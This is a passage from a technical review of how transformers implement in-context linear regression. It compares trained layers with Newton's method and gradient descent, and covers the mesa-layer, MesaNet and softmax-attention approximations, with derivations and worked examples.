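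They compared these guesses with candidate algorithms in two ways. Error similarity is the cosine similarity between the network's 40 errors on a prompt (after one example, after two, and so on) and the candidate's. Weight similarity is the cosine similarity between their induced weight vectors. For each layer, they searched for the number of steps at which the candidate is most similar to the network, which they call the best-matching number of steps. If the network and the candidate converge equally fast, this number grows by a constant amount per layer. If the candidate is much slower, the increase gets larger with each layer.

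Even a layer that has learned nothing has an error similarity to OLS of about 0.5. Always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 20 at each of the 40 positions, or 800 in total. OLS has an average squared error of 20 − t after t examples and none from the 20th on, which adds up to 190. The two lists of errors overlap because OLS also predicts zero along directions that the context does not cover, and their similarity is about √(190/800) = 0.49. The first two layers have learned nothing yet, as their similarity to Newton after about 20 steps is 0.51 and their induced weight vectors have almost no similarity to those of Newton or gradient descent. These layers probably still have to combine each x with its y, since the prompt gives them as separate tokens.

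### Three Newton steps per layer

From layer 3 on, the predictions improve quickly. The table gives the best-matching number of steps for three methods, with the error similarity in brackets. Where several numbers of steps tie, it gives the range.

| Layer | Iterative Newton | Gradient descent | Conjugate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.870) | 1 (0.937) |
| 4 | 5 (0.923) | 50 (0.831) | 2 (0.923) |
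| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 50 (0.905) | 4 (0.930) |
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 50 (0.946) | 7 (0.957) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | about 250 (0.974) | 12–18 (0.982) |
| 8 | 16–19 (0.988) | 400–1,000 (0.982) | 24–34 (0.990) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 900 or more (0.986) | 37 or more (0.994) |
| 12 | 21 (0.994) | about 1,250 (0.987) | 36 or more (0.994) |

Between layers 3 and 9, the best-matching number of Newton steps rises from 2 to 20, an average of three per layer. Weight similarity gives an even more regular series of 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 steps for layers 3 to 7. The best-matching number of gradient steps instead grows roughly exponentially. The table shows this only coarsely because the comparison behind it jumps from 1 gradient step to 50, which also lowers the gradient-descent scores for layers 3 to 5. When Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with gradient steps on a logarithmic scale, the best matches followed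 a straight line.

Conjugate gradient is a faster method related to gradient descent. It chooses each search direction to avoid undoing earlier progress, and the number of steps it needs grows with √κ instead of κ. The number of its steps that best matches a layer still roughly doubles with each layer from 3 to 8, so conjugate gradient also converges more slowly than the transformer. BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that builds up an estimate of the inverse of S from changes in the gradient, keeps pace with the transformer from layer 6 to layer 11, much as Newton's method does. L-BFGS, a variant of BFGS with a short memory, does not keep pace.

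The last few layers add little. Fu and colleagues suggest that the error is already so small by then that training does little to make these layers reduce it precisely. The final layer nearly matches OLS, except that the similarity dips when there are about as many examples as dimensions. Fu and colleagues attribute the dip to double descent, a peak in the error of OLS near that point. But exact OLS has no such peak when the labels are noiseless, so another explanation is more likely. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of S is often close to zero. OLS still recovers w along the corresponding direction, while an iterative method that stops early does not. The network's similarity to Newton's method with a limited number of steps shows no such dip, which fits this explanation and is evidence for an iterative calculation over an exact one.

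The pattern also appeared in other settings. A network with one head per layer advanced more slowly, at a little over two Newton steps per layer between layers 4 and 12, but finished at about the same place. A 24-layer network also converged faster and faster in its middle layers. Networks trained on labels with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 did the same when compared with a version of Newton's method that inverts S + λI instead of S. When small two-layer neural networks generated the labels, the best-matching number of gradient steps again grew exponentially, though the similarity to gradient descent was much lower than on linear tasks.

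### One Newton step doubles the gradient steps

The identity between k Newton steps and $2^k$ gradient steps explains why a steady count for one method goes with an exponential count for the other. To derive it, let ŵ be the OLS solution, so that $X^\top y = S\hat w$, and let $R_k = I - M_kS$ measure how far Newton's estimate $M_k$ is from an inverse of S. Newton's weight vector is then

$$w_k=M_kX^\top y=(I-R_k)\,\hat w,$$

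and inserting the update rule $M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k$ gives

$$R_{k+1}=I-2M_kS+M_kSM_kS=(I-M_kS)^2=R_k^2.$$

Each Newton step therefore squares $R_k$. If the estimate starts at $M_0=\eta I$, then $R_k=(I-\eta S)^{2^k}$. Gradient descent from zero with step size $\eta$ multiplies its remaining error by $I-\eta S$ at every step, so its weight vector after $m$ steps is $(I-(I-\eta S)^m)\,\hat w$. Thus $k$ Newton steps give the same weight vector as $m=2^k$ steps of gradient descent.

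In the two-example context, S has diagonal entries 1 and 4, and $X^\top y$ = (1, 4). Starting from η = 0.2, the two diagonal entries of Newton's estimate develop as follows:

$$(0.2,\;0.2)\to(0.36,\;0.24)\to(0.590,\;0.250)\to(0.832,\;0.250).$$

Multiplying the last pair by (1, 4) gives (0.83, 1.00), which is also the weight vector after eight gradient steps, because both methods leave $0.8^8$ ≈ 17% of the error in the first coordinate.

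Fu and colleagues start from $M_0=\alpha S$ rather than ηI, which gives $R_k=(I-\alpha S^2)^{2^k}$. This corresponds to $2^k$ steps of gradient descent with αS as a preconditioner, which is unhelpful because it squares the condition number. With α = 0.05 in the two-example context, three Newton steps reach only (0.34, 1.00). Five steps reach (0.81, 1.00), about where three steps from 0.2I end. In general, starting at αS adds about log₂ κ steps.

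α has to stay strictly below the value stated in their paper, which is 1/8 in the two-example context. Starting there, Newton's estimate for the second coordinate goes from 0.5 to 0 in one step and stays at 0, although the correct value is 0.25. Since the Newton runs in the experiments come close to OLS, Fu and colleagues presumably used a smaller α in practice.

The starting point also affects how to read the result of three Newton steps per layer. After k steps from αS, Newton's method has mostly learned the directions whose eigenvalues exceed about $2^{-k/2}$ times the largest one. Gradient descent has learned those above about 1/m after m steps. The two are therefore at a similar stage when m is about $2^{k/2}$, so from this start it takes two Newton steps to double the number of gradient steps. This estimate agrees fairly well with the table:

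| Layer | Newton steps k | Estimate $2^{k/2}$ | Best-matching gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 32 | 50 |
| 7 | 14 | 128 | about 250 |
| 8 | 16–19 | 256–724 | 400–1,000 |
| 9 | 20 | 1,024 | 900 or more |
| 12 | 21 | 1,448 | about 1,250 |

Three Newton steps per layer thus multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by about $2^{1.5}$ ≈ 2.8. If Newton's method had started at ηI in the comparison, the same network would have matched about one and a half steps per layer. The trend would still be linear, but the number three depends on the starting point.

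### Ill-conditioned inputs

Badly conditioned inputs slow gradient descent, so they should separate the candidates more clearly. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an input covariance that had ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1, for a condition number of 100. They drew the eigenvectors at random for every context, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for the uneven scaling. The conditioning is even worse in a finite sample. By random-matrix theory, the condition number of S for 40 examples is roughly 1,700, compared with about 34 for inputs without a preferred direction.

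The transformer still solved the task in 12 layers. Its final predictions resembled those of Newton's method after about 21 steps, as before, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. Layers 4 to 7 best matched 5, 9, 13 and 18 Newton steps, a slightly faster advance than on the easier data. BFGS again improved at a similar rate to the transformer from layer 4 to layer 11.

This is the best evidence in the paper against plain gradient descent. A network that takes one plain gradient step per layer would make very little progress in the directions with small eigenvalues after 12 layers, whatever its step size. However, the match with Newton's method is looser here. Weight similarity never exceeds 0.935, compared with 0.974 on the easier data, so the network's solution differs noticeably from Newton's at every number of steps tried.

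### How much the speed reveals

Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximately implements "some second-order method", meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. They don't single out iterative Newton because BFGS also matches the transformer. The similarity scores alone cannot establish even this broader claim. Gradient descent with enough steps fits layers 6 to 12 slightly better than Newton on weight similarity (0.973 against 0.968 at layer 7, for example) and slightly worse on error similarity. Conjugate gradient scores at least as well as Newton on error similarity in every row of the table. The case for a second-order method therefore depends almost entirely on the number of steps per layer.

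By the identity, k Newton steps and $2^k$ gradient steps can produce the same weight vector, so no measurement of predictions could distinguish them. The step counts do rule out a network whose layers each take one plain gradient step, or a fixed number of them. Other relatives of gradient descent remain possible. GD++, for example, changes the inputs between gradient steps and so reaches a rate of the same order as Newton's, as Vladymyrov and colleagues proved and Fu and colleagues acknowledge. The polynomial degree of its predictions can triple with each layer, which is compatible with the observed growth factor of about 2.8. The rule that Lutz and colleagues extracted from linear transformers also combines gradient-like and Newton-like updates, so a method's speed is a poor guide to whether to call it gradient descent or Newton's method.

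Fu and colleagues also cite proofs that gradient-based methods in general need at least on the order of log(1/ε) steps to converge. These proofs cover methods that access the problem only through gradients at successive points. An attention layer can access and transform the examples themselves, so the bounds do not apply to it directly.

The contrast between BFGS and conjugate gradient is weaker evidence than it seems. According to a textbook result, if BFGS starts from the identity matrix and uses exact line searches, it takes the same steps as conjugate gradient on a quadratic loss such as this one. In exact arithmetic, both then solve a 20-dimensional problem in at most 20 steps. But the published similarities for conjugate gradient still change between 20 and 40 steps, so rounding errors or implementation details probably slowed it down. The different results for the two methods may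 reflect how the researchers ran them more than how the transformer works.

The retrained read-outs add another uncertainty, because a read-out can combine several intermediate results into a prediction that the network itself never forms. Suppose a layer's hidden state contained the predictions after one and after two gradient steps. In the two-example context, the weight vectors for these predictions are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.36, 0.96). Subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 6.25 gives (1, 1), the exact solution. A trained read-out has to use the same coefficients for all contexts, so it could not be this accurate in general, but it could still make a layer look more advanced than it is.

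A comparison with an LSTM suggests that the transformer's gradual improvement comes from its layers and not from the read-outs alone. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and has a fixed-size memory. Fu and colleagues trained a 10-layer LSTM on the same task and also gave each layer a new read-out. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, and a read-out on the first layer did as well as the full model. The LSTM's error stayed at about the level reached by five steps of Newton's method. Its errors most resembled those of online gradient descent, which takes one step per example as the examples arrive (a similarity of 0.954, against 0.920 for Newton's method). When the researchers reused an earlier example as the query, the LSTM did better on recent examples than on old ones, unlike both the transformer and Newton's method after five steps.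 The comparison cannot show whether the read-outs exaggerate the transformer's speed.

Any predictor that moves steadily from zero toward OLS will resemble some step of Newton's method at every layer, so its best-match score should be high. How the best-matching step number grows is more informative, and Fu and colleagues checked this on known algorithms. The trend was exponential for Newton against gradient descent, linear for Newton against itself, and linear after enough steps for Newton against BFGS. The procedure can therefore compare convergence rates, but it cannot distinguish algorithms that converge at similar rates. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes the convergence rates of standard transformers only as reminiscent of iterative algorithms.

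### Can the network fit Newton's method?

Fu and colleagues support their interpretation with a construction in which k Newton steps take k + 8 layers: three to set up the first estimate, one per Newton step, and five to form the prediction. The construction never stores the matrix $M_k$, which would have 400 entries in 20 dimensions. Each example's token holds only $x_j$ and the product $M_kx_j$. Attention can then compute

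$$\sum_j M_kx_j\,(M_kx_j\cdot x_t)=M_kSM_kx_t$$

for every token t, and subtracting this from $2M_kx_t$ gives $M_{k+1}x_t$. The width therefore grows only in proportion to the input dimension. The trained networks have a similar requirement. For 20-dimensional inputs, 12-layer networks with one head matched OLS when their hidden states had 32 or 64 entries, but not when they had fewer. This agrees with the construction but does not single it out, since gradient descent and GD++ also need a width proportional to the dimension.

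However, the construction needs 29 layers to take 21 Newton steps, while the trained network achieves a similar result with 12. The network therefore does not follow this construction one step per layer. It must use either a more compact version of Newton's method or another algorithm with a similar convergence rate.

*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) reduces the overhead to three layers with linear attention and still uses one layer per Newton step. It also compares trained linear-attention networks of one to six layers with Newton's method and with a third-order variant, which cubes $R_k$ each step instead of squaring it. On ten-dimensional tasks with 50 examples, the networks' outputs lay between those of the two methods when the number of layers equalled the number of steps.

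The highest matrix power each method can reach explains this. Two linear-attention layers can reach the 9th power of a matrix. Two steps of ordinary Newton, starting from a multiple of the matrix, reach the 7th power, and two third-order steps reach the 17th. Linear attention can therefore reach a slightly higher power than ordinary Newton in the same number of steps, but not as high as the third-order method. This is just over one Newton step per layer, well below the three that Fu and colleagues found in a full transformer, although the two papers used different comparisons.

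The match also held only for queries like those seen in training. When one coordinate of the query was moved far outside its usual range, the networks' predictions were no longer linear in the query, as they are for every version of Newton's method. The networks probably deviate because they include the query token in their own attention sums, which adds higher powers of the query to the prediction. These terms barely affect the training loss for queries of ordinary size, so training does little to remove them.

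## Next-token training and the mesa-layer

The networks described so far were trained on regression problems in which inputs and labels had fixed positions and the loss counted only errors on the labels. Language models instead learn to predict every next token from the tokens before it, and nothing marks one token as an input and another as its label. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tested whether transformers also learn a regression algorithm from this kind of training.

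### Predicting the next state

Their sequences came from simulated dynamical systems. In the simplest kind, each state follows from the one before:

$$s_{t+1}=W^*s_t+\text{noise}.$$

W* is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. The researchers drew a new W* for every sequence. They mostly used sequences of 50 ten-dimensional states. They trained each network to predict every next state, with squared error as the loss.

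To predict well, a network has to estimate W* from the sequence itself. If the first three states are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), then W* turns vectors by 90 degrees and the next state should be (0, −1). With noise, the natural estimate after t states is the matrix Φ that minimizes

$$L_t(\Phi)=\tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2.$$

This is linear regression, with each state as an input and the next state as its label. Each row of Φ is the weight vector for one coordinate of the label.

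Two other kinds of sequence were harder. In one, the network received only five-dimensional projections of a 15-dimensional state. In the other, a random nonlinear function changed each state before W* acted on it.

### Token binding

In a raw sequence, as in prompts that give x and y separate tokens, each input and its label start out in neighbouring tokens. If a trained transformer does regression on such pairs, an early layer should copy each state into the next token. Von Oswald and colleagues found this copying, called token binding, in the first layer of their trained transformers.

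Three measurements suggest that the first layer uses mainly the current and previous tokens. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, its attention went almost entirely to these two tokens, whatever the states were. A linear probe on the first layer's output at position 50 could decode state 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for earlier states. The derivatives of the first layer's output, which do not depend on a trained probe, were also large only for the current and previous states.

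The partly hidden systems are a stricter test, because a single observation no longer determines the next one. Without noise, k observations of five numbers each can determine a 15-dimensional state only if 5k ≥ 15, so the network needs at least three observations. The probe could decode the current observation and the four before it. Longer windows help average out noise, which may be why the network copied more than three.

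Token binding does not show what the later layers do with the pairs. An induction head, a two-layer circuit that other researchers had found in language models, starts with the same copying step, then finds earlier tokens similar to the current one and predicts what followed them. Von Oswald and colleagues compared an idealized version of this rule with regularized least squares in 4 to 60 dimensions, with contexts four times as long as the dimension. The similarity rule got worse as the dimension grew, while least squares barely changed. Trained networks also kept nearly the same loss in high dimensions when linear attention replaced any one softmax layer after the first, which would be surprising if they relied on sharp softmax retrieval.

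### One layer, one gradient step

To study the regression step alone, the researchers gave a single layer of linear attention tokens that were already bound, of the form (0, s_t, s_{t−1}). With earlier states as keys, the states that followed them as values and the current state as the query vector, the layer can write

$$\eta\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'+1}\,(s_{t'}\cdot s_t)$$

into the empty slot. This is the prediction after one gradient step on $L_t$ from Φ = 0. The causal mask does no harm here, since it gives each position exactly the pairs that have already occurred. One layer thus takes a separate gradient step for every position at once.

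After training, the layer's loss matched that of one gradient step with a tuned step size and starting matrix. The trained weight products had the expected pattern, plus some faint additional structure. Averaging them with the constructed products left the loss almost unchanged. The match also held for systems whose states shrink over time.

A control experiment used the same W* for every sequence, so the network could store it. The single layer did far better than one gradient step, and its weights had no comparable structure. The layer therefore learns the gradient step only when the training data require learning from the context. As in ordinary regression, though, one layer of linear attention is too limited to do much else with such data.

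### Why stacked gradient steps are biased

With a causal mask, stacking this layer does not produce several steps of gradient descent. The second step needs the current model's errors on all the examples, but each token stores the error of its own model, which the first layer fitted only to the examples up to that token.

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, worked out the consequences for ordinary regression. Position j has its own weight vector $w_j$, and each layer changes it by

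$$w_j\leftarrow w_j+\eta\sum_{i\le j}(y_i-w_i\cdot x_i)\,x_i.$$

The error on example i comes from $w_i$, not from $w_j$. With a suitable step size, the updates stop only when every $w_i$ fits its own example exactly. Since the sums for positions j and j − 1 differ only in the last term, the final vectors satisfy

$$w_j=w_{j-1}+\frac{y_j-w_{j-1}\cdot x_j}{\|x_j\|^2}\,x_j.$$

This is online gradient descent, which never revisits earlier examples.

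Suppose the context contains x = (1, 0) with y = 1 and x = (1, 1) with y = 2. Full attention converges to the correct w = (1, 1). Under the mask, the first position converges to w = (1, 0) and the second to w = (1.5, 0.5). The second position's w predicts the second label correctly but gives 1.5 instead of 1 for the first, and adding layers does not fix this.

Without noise, and with inputs that have no preferred direction, each example removes on average a fraction 1/d of the squared error in w. In 20 dimensions, 13% would remain after 40 examples, whereas OLS needs 20 examples to remove it all. With noisy labels, the error never disappears, because the steps do not shrink as examples accumulate. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, softmax transformers also did worse with a causal mask than when the examples could all attend to one another. Next-token training needs the mask, because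 without it each token could attend to the next token, which the model is being trained to predict.

### Transforming the query instead

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed a different multi-layer algorithm that avoids this bias. For position t, let

$$S_t=\sum_{t'<t}s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top,\qquad G_t=\sum_{t'<t}s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top.$$

$S_t$ is the data matrix of the regression problem. (The paper writes it as SSᵀ, with the states as the columns of S.) Ridge regression with penalty 1/λ predicts

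$$G_t\,(S_t+I/\lambda)^{-1}s_t.$$

The algorithm first approximates the vector $(S_t+I/\lambda)^{-1}s_t$ over several layers. A final layer then uses this vector as its query and performs the gradient step from zero, which amounts to multiplying the vector by $G_t$.

The approximation can start from z = 0 and repeat

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\left(s_t-(S_t+I/\lambda)\,z\right).$$

This update leaves z unchanged only when z is the desired vector. The product $S_tz$ takes the most computation, and one linear attention layer can compute it using the original states as both keys and values. The mask causes no bias because those states stay the same in every layer and only the vector z at the current position changes.

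The result is still closely related to gradient descent. After k updates of z, the prediction $G_tz$ equals that of k gradient steps on the ridge loss, because both have the form $G_t\,p(S_t)\,s_t$ with the same polynomial $p$. The proposed version also adds a fraction of the previous change to each update and uses separate coefficients for each layer. This is the Chebyshev method, a form of momentum, and it reduces the number of steps from order κ to order √κ. It is still slower than GD++ or Newton's method on badly conditioned data.

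### The mesa-layer

If a deep transformer spends many layers approximating a least-squares solution, a single layer that computes it exactly should be able to replace them. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer, the mesa-layer. From the keys, values and query vectors of ordinary attention, it finds

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\ \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|v_i-\Phi k_i\|^2+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2$$

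and outputs $\hat\Phi_tq_t$. Training sets λ and the matrices that produce the keys, values and query vectors. It thereby chooses the regression problem, while the solver is built in.

Setting the gradient to zero gives $\hat\Phi_t(\sum k_ik_i^\top+I/\lambda)=\sum v_ik_i^\top$, so

$$\hat\Phi_t=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}v_ik_i^\top\Big)R_t,\qquad R_t=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}k_ik_i^\top+I/\lambda\Big)^{-1}.$$

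When the penalty is very strong, $R_t$ is close to λI and the layer reduces to linear attention with an output factor of λ.

Computing a new inverse at each position would be expensive. But each new token adds only the matrix $k_tk_t^\top$, so the Sherman–Morrison formula can update the previous inverse:

$$R_t=R_{t-1}-\frac{R_{t-1}k_tk_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1+k_t^\top R_{t-1}k_t},\qquad R_0=\lambda I.$$

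In the two-example context with x = (1, 0), y = 1 and x = (0, 2), y = 2, take λ = 1. R starts with diagonal entries (1, 1). The first key changes them to (0.5, 1) and the second to (0.5, 0.2). Multiplying R by $X^\top y$ = (1, 4) gives (0.5, 0.8), the ridge solution with penalty 1.

The researchers then trained a two-layer transformer with one softmax layer to bind tokens and one mesa-layer to solve the regression. It had the lowest error of all their models on all three kinds of sequence, and ordinary softmax transformers came closer to that error with more layers.

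This result fits the hypothesis, but on linear systems a suitably regularized mesa-layer computes the best available prediction, so any accurate network must approach its performance. A single mesa-layer also did well in the control experiment with a fixed W*, where the researchers found no sign of an inner optimizer. The replacement test therefore shows that regularized least squares describes the function that deep networks approach well, but it doesn't show how their layers compute that function.

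### A six-layer model with 16 numbers per head

To study the steps more closely, von Oswald and colleagues examined the weights of a six-layer linear-attention network with four heads per layer, trained on tokens that were already bound. Each head's two 40 × 40 weight products together contain 3,200 numbers. Most of their structure lay on the diagonals of smaller square blocks, so the researchers replaced each block with the identity matrix multiplied by the mean of the block's diagonal, which left 16 numbers per head.

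The compressed network had almost the same test loss as the original, and so did a network halfway between the two. This is evidence that the trained network runs a simple algorithm, but it doesn't show which one. Random orthogonal systems with Gaussian starting states have no preferred direction, so multiples of the identity are expected, and plain gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's method can all take this form. The compressed version also still uses 384 numbers, sixteen per head, and the researchers found its formula too convoluted to match exactly with their own construction.

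They therefore trained separate linear probes for each layer and position. A target probe predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the hidden state. Its accuracy should improve steadily with depth if the layers gradually refine a prediction. A preconditioning probe predicts $(S_t+I/\lambda)^{-1}s_t$, the vector that the proposed algorithm builds up before its final step. Both probes became more accurate with depth and with longer contexts, in the linear network and in softmax transformers. In the control with a fixed W*, the preconditioning probe worked poorly and hardly improved from layer to layer.

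The preconditioning probe is more informative than the prediction probe, because any accurate network must eventually represent its prediction. A stack of plain gradient steps leaves its inputs unchanged and never forms the preconditioned vector, so successfully decoding that vector is evidence against such a stack. But it doesn't distinguish the proposed algorithm from faster ones. In the construction by Fu and colleagues, each token holds a running estimate of the same vector, computed by Newton's method, and GD++ also shrinks its inputs along the directions with large eigenvalues. As with other probes, successful decoding doesn't show that the network uses the vector.

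### Do matching loss curves identify the algorithm?

For full softmax transformers, much of the evidence comes from loss curves. As context length grew, the error of a three-layer network fell almost exactly as it did for three steps of the proposed algorithm, and a seven-layer network matched seven steps. The curves also matched on the partly hidden and nonlinear systems once the researchers gave the algorithm a suitable window of observations or the true nonlinear features.

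The algorithm's coefficients were tuned for the lowest error, not for similarity to the transformer. This makes the match more convincing than if they had been fitted to the transformer, because that fitting could have reproduced the transformer's particular mistakes.

But two predictors can have the same average error and disagree on every sequence. If the next state is (1, 0), the predictions (0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2) both have a squared error of 0.04, but the squared distance between them is 0.08. Comparing the predictions sequence by sequence would be a better test, especially for the less accurate three-layer network.

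Layers and steps also correspond less exactly than they appear to. Seven steps of the algorithm consist of six updates of z and one final gradient step, all on bound tokens. The seven-layer transformer uses its first layer for binding, which leaves six layers for these seven steps. If it runs this algorithm, at least one layer must do more than one step's work.

Fu and colleagues found much faster progress in their 12-layer network. Conjugate gradient, another method with √κ convergence, could not match it. The two results don't directly contradict each other. Two depths are too few to establish how the matching number of steps grows with depth, and noise sets a minimum error that can hide further progress by a faster method.

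### From sequences to regression

More distinctive evidence came from a task outside the training distribution. After next-token training, von Oswald and colleagues gave the softmax transformers regression prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The inputs were independent Gaussian vectors, and the labels were W*x for a new orthogonal matrix W*. Without further training, the transformers' error rose briefly and then fell as the prompt grew longer.

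Token binding explains the rise. The first layer pairs every token with the next, so it forms the spurious pair (y₁, x₂) as well as the correct pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). A prompt with n examples contains n correct pairs and n − 1 spurious ones. Least squares fitted to this mixture showed the same early rise and a similar curve afterwards.

The spurious pairs also limit prediction accuracy. In a long prompt they add nothing on average to $G_t$, since each x is independent of the previous y, but they double $S_t$. Least squares then converges to W*/2, so it predicts half the correct value, and its error is a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

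The researchers reduced the problem without changing the transformer's weights by training a single separator token to go between examples, which improved performance considerably. A learned 20-token prefix appeared to help further with the first few examples.

This experiment is a better test of the hypothesis than accuracy on the training task, because the proposed mechanism predicts a specific mistake. However, the mistake comes from which pairs enter the regression, and any least-squares solver given the same pairs would make it.

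### When training reaches a gradient step

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, training one linear layer by gradient flow on the next-token loss converges to a layer that takes one gradient step from zero. The proof assumes a noiseless system in which W is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers with absolute value 1, so each coordinate rotates independently in the complex plane. It also assumes that the coordinates of the first state are independent and have the same distribution, with mean zero and finite moments.

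The proof assumes starting weights in which one block of each weight product is a multiple of the identity and everything else is zero. A layer with these weights already computes a gradient step, as in the theorem by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, so the proof mainly establishes the step size that training finds. In simulations with small random starting weights, Zheng and colleagues still obtained a diagonal structure, but with different step sizes for different coordinates. They also proved that training does not end at a plain gradient step when every sequence starts from the all-ones vector. In simulations of that case, the trained layer appeared to implement some form of preconditioned gradient descent.

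Even where the theorem holds, the layer may predict badly. For Gaussian first states and long training sequences, Zheng and colleagues proved that its predictions are on average one fifth of the correct values. A coordinate that starts at x has magnitude |x| throughout the sequence, so in a long context the corresponding entry of the averaged data matrix is x². A gradient step of size c therefore predicts cx² times the correct value. With unit variance, the squared error is smallest when c equals the mean of x⁴ divided by the mean of x⁶, which is 3/15, or one fifth. Since x² averages 1, the ratio of the prediction to the correct value, cx², averages one fifth.

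The failure is less severe when measured by the loss, because large coordinates count for more and the layer predicts them better. By the same calculation, the layer's error is still 40% of the error from always predicting zero. More data from the same sequence does not help, although it would in ordinary regression with fresh Gaussian inputs.

Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (*On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, 2026) added noise and hidden states. Their layer receives a single noisy number at each time step and predicts the last number in the sequence. They scored only this prediction, so this is not full next-token training, and the causal mask makes no difference to a single layer. They proved that implementing one gradient step from zero minimizes the loss when each prediction uses only the previous number. But the regression then has a single weight, so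 preconditioning only changes the step size.

With windows of two or more numbers, the trained layers did not take a plain gradient step. Vladarean and colleagues compare them to two steps of preconditioned conjugate gradient. For windows of four, a direction in the trained layer's formula had a cosine similarity of 0.88 or 0.93 to the corresponding conjugate-gradient direction, depending on the data. They calculated these similarities from averages over many sequences, so the results do not show that the directions agree within individual contexts.

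Part of their formula also has a simpler interpretation. Two conjugate-gradient steps multiply the data matrix by a gradient that depends on the context, whereas the trained layer multiplies it by a fixed vector q stored in the weights. For a quadratic loss, the gradient at any w is the data matrix times w plus the gradient at zero, so the term containing q and the ordinary gradient term together form one preconditioned gradient at a fixed, nonzero starting point. A further correction term remains, but the comparison with a second conjugate-gradient step is only an analogy.

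### Building the solver into larger models

The original mesa-layer updates its matrix inverse one token at a time, which makes training slow on parallel hardware. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Sherman–Morrison update with conjugate gradient. Its layer solves for $(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$, where $H_t$ is a sum of the matrices $k_ik_i^\top$ that gives less weight to older tokens and $\Lambda$ is a learned diagonal penalty. Most of the computation in each conjugate-gradient step is the product of $H_t$ with a vector, which existing software for linear attention can compute for many positions in parallel. With zero steps, the layer is ordinary linear attention with forgetting.

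The MesaNet language models had up to a billion parameters and were trained with 30 conjugate-gradient steps per layer. On average, MesaNet predicted text about as well as a transformer of the same size and better than earlier recurrent models, which compress the past into a memory of fixed size. It was better than the transformer early in a text and worse later on. At a billion parameters, it scored 41.8% on tests of recalling information from the context, compared with 52.3% for the transformer.

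The number of steps a layer needs depends on its inputs. In most layers, one or two heads had condition numbers that grew with the length of the text, while the problems in the other heads stayed easy to solve. Letting each head stop once its error was small enough reduced the average number of steps from 30 to about nine without hurting performance.

MesaNet shows that least-squares layers are useful in language models. It is weak evidence on whether ordinary transformers acquire such solvers, because its designers built in the optimizer and training only had to find the problems for it to solve. On the synthetic sequences, softmax transformers approached the mesa-layer's performance as they got deeper but did not exceed it. In language, they surpass it on recall, so their computation there cannot be just a slower approximation of the same least-squares calculation.

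## Softmax attention and layer normalization

The theorems that equate a trained layer with a gradient step all assume linear attention. Standard transformers use softmax attention and layer normalization, which both involve division, unlike linear attention and plain gradient descent. This division might disturb a gradient step, but it might also let a network do something better.

### Small and large attention scores

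Take a softmax head with the inputs as keys and the labels as values. It multiplies each dot product $x_i\cdot x$ by a factor ω before the softmax, and multiplies its output by a factor μ. When the scores are small, the exponential of a score s is about 1 + s, so the attention weights are roughly

$$a_i\approx\frac1n\left(1+\omega\,(x_i-\bar x)\cdot x\right),$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean input of the n examples. The output becomes

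$$\mu\sum_i a_iy_i\;\approx\;\mu\,\bar y+\frac{\mu\omega}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)\cdot x.$$

The first term is the average label, which does not depend on the query. The second is one gradient step from zero, with the inputs measured from their mean. A single head cannot remove the first term by making ω small, because the second is proportional to μω. A smaller ω therefore requires a larger μ, which also magnifies the average label.

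When the scores are large, the head puts most of its weight on a few examples and averages their labels. Statisticians call such a similarity-weighted average kernel smoothing. If all inputs have the same length, a larger dot product means a smaller distance, and the softmax weights fall off with distance along a Gaussian curve. If the lengths differ, long inputs get extra weight. In the two-example context, the query (1, 1) is closer to (1, 0) but has a larger dot product with (0, 2), so a head with a large ω predicts 2, the label of the more distant example. (That happens to be the right answer here.)

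A second head can remove the average term if it uses −ω and −μ, because the two average labels then cancel and the two gradient terms add. All other even powers of ω cancel too, so the remaining error is of third order. The table shows this for the query (1, 1), with μ = 1 for the single head and μ = ±1/(2ω) for the pair. The formula predicts 0.25 for the pair.

| ω | One head | One head, small-score formula | Two opposite heads |
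|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.525 | 1.525 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1.731 | 1.750 | 0.231 |
| 10 | 2.000 | 4.000 | 0.050 |

The value 0.25 is far from the correct label of 2 because subtracting the mean from only two inputs removes half the information in them. The loss is minor in longer contexts. For Gaussian inputs, a centred gradient step on n examples with the best step size has the same expected error as a plain one on n − 1.

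The same trick works for whole networks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that 2H softmax heads can approximate any H heads of linear attention if the tokens average to about zero. The constructions for linear attention therefore carry over, but only approximately, because softmax attention provably cannot multiply exactly.

### What one trained softmax layer computes

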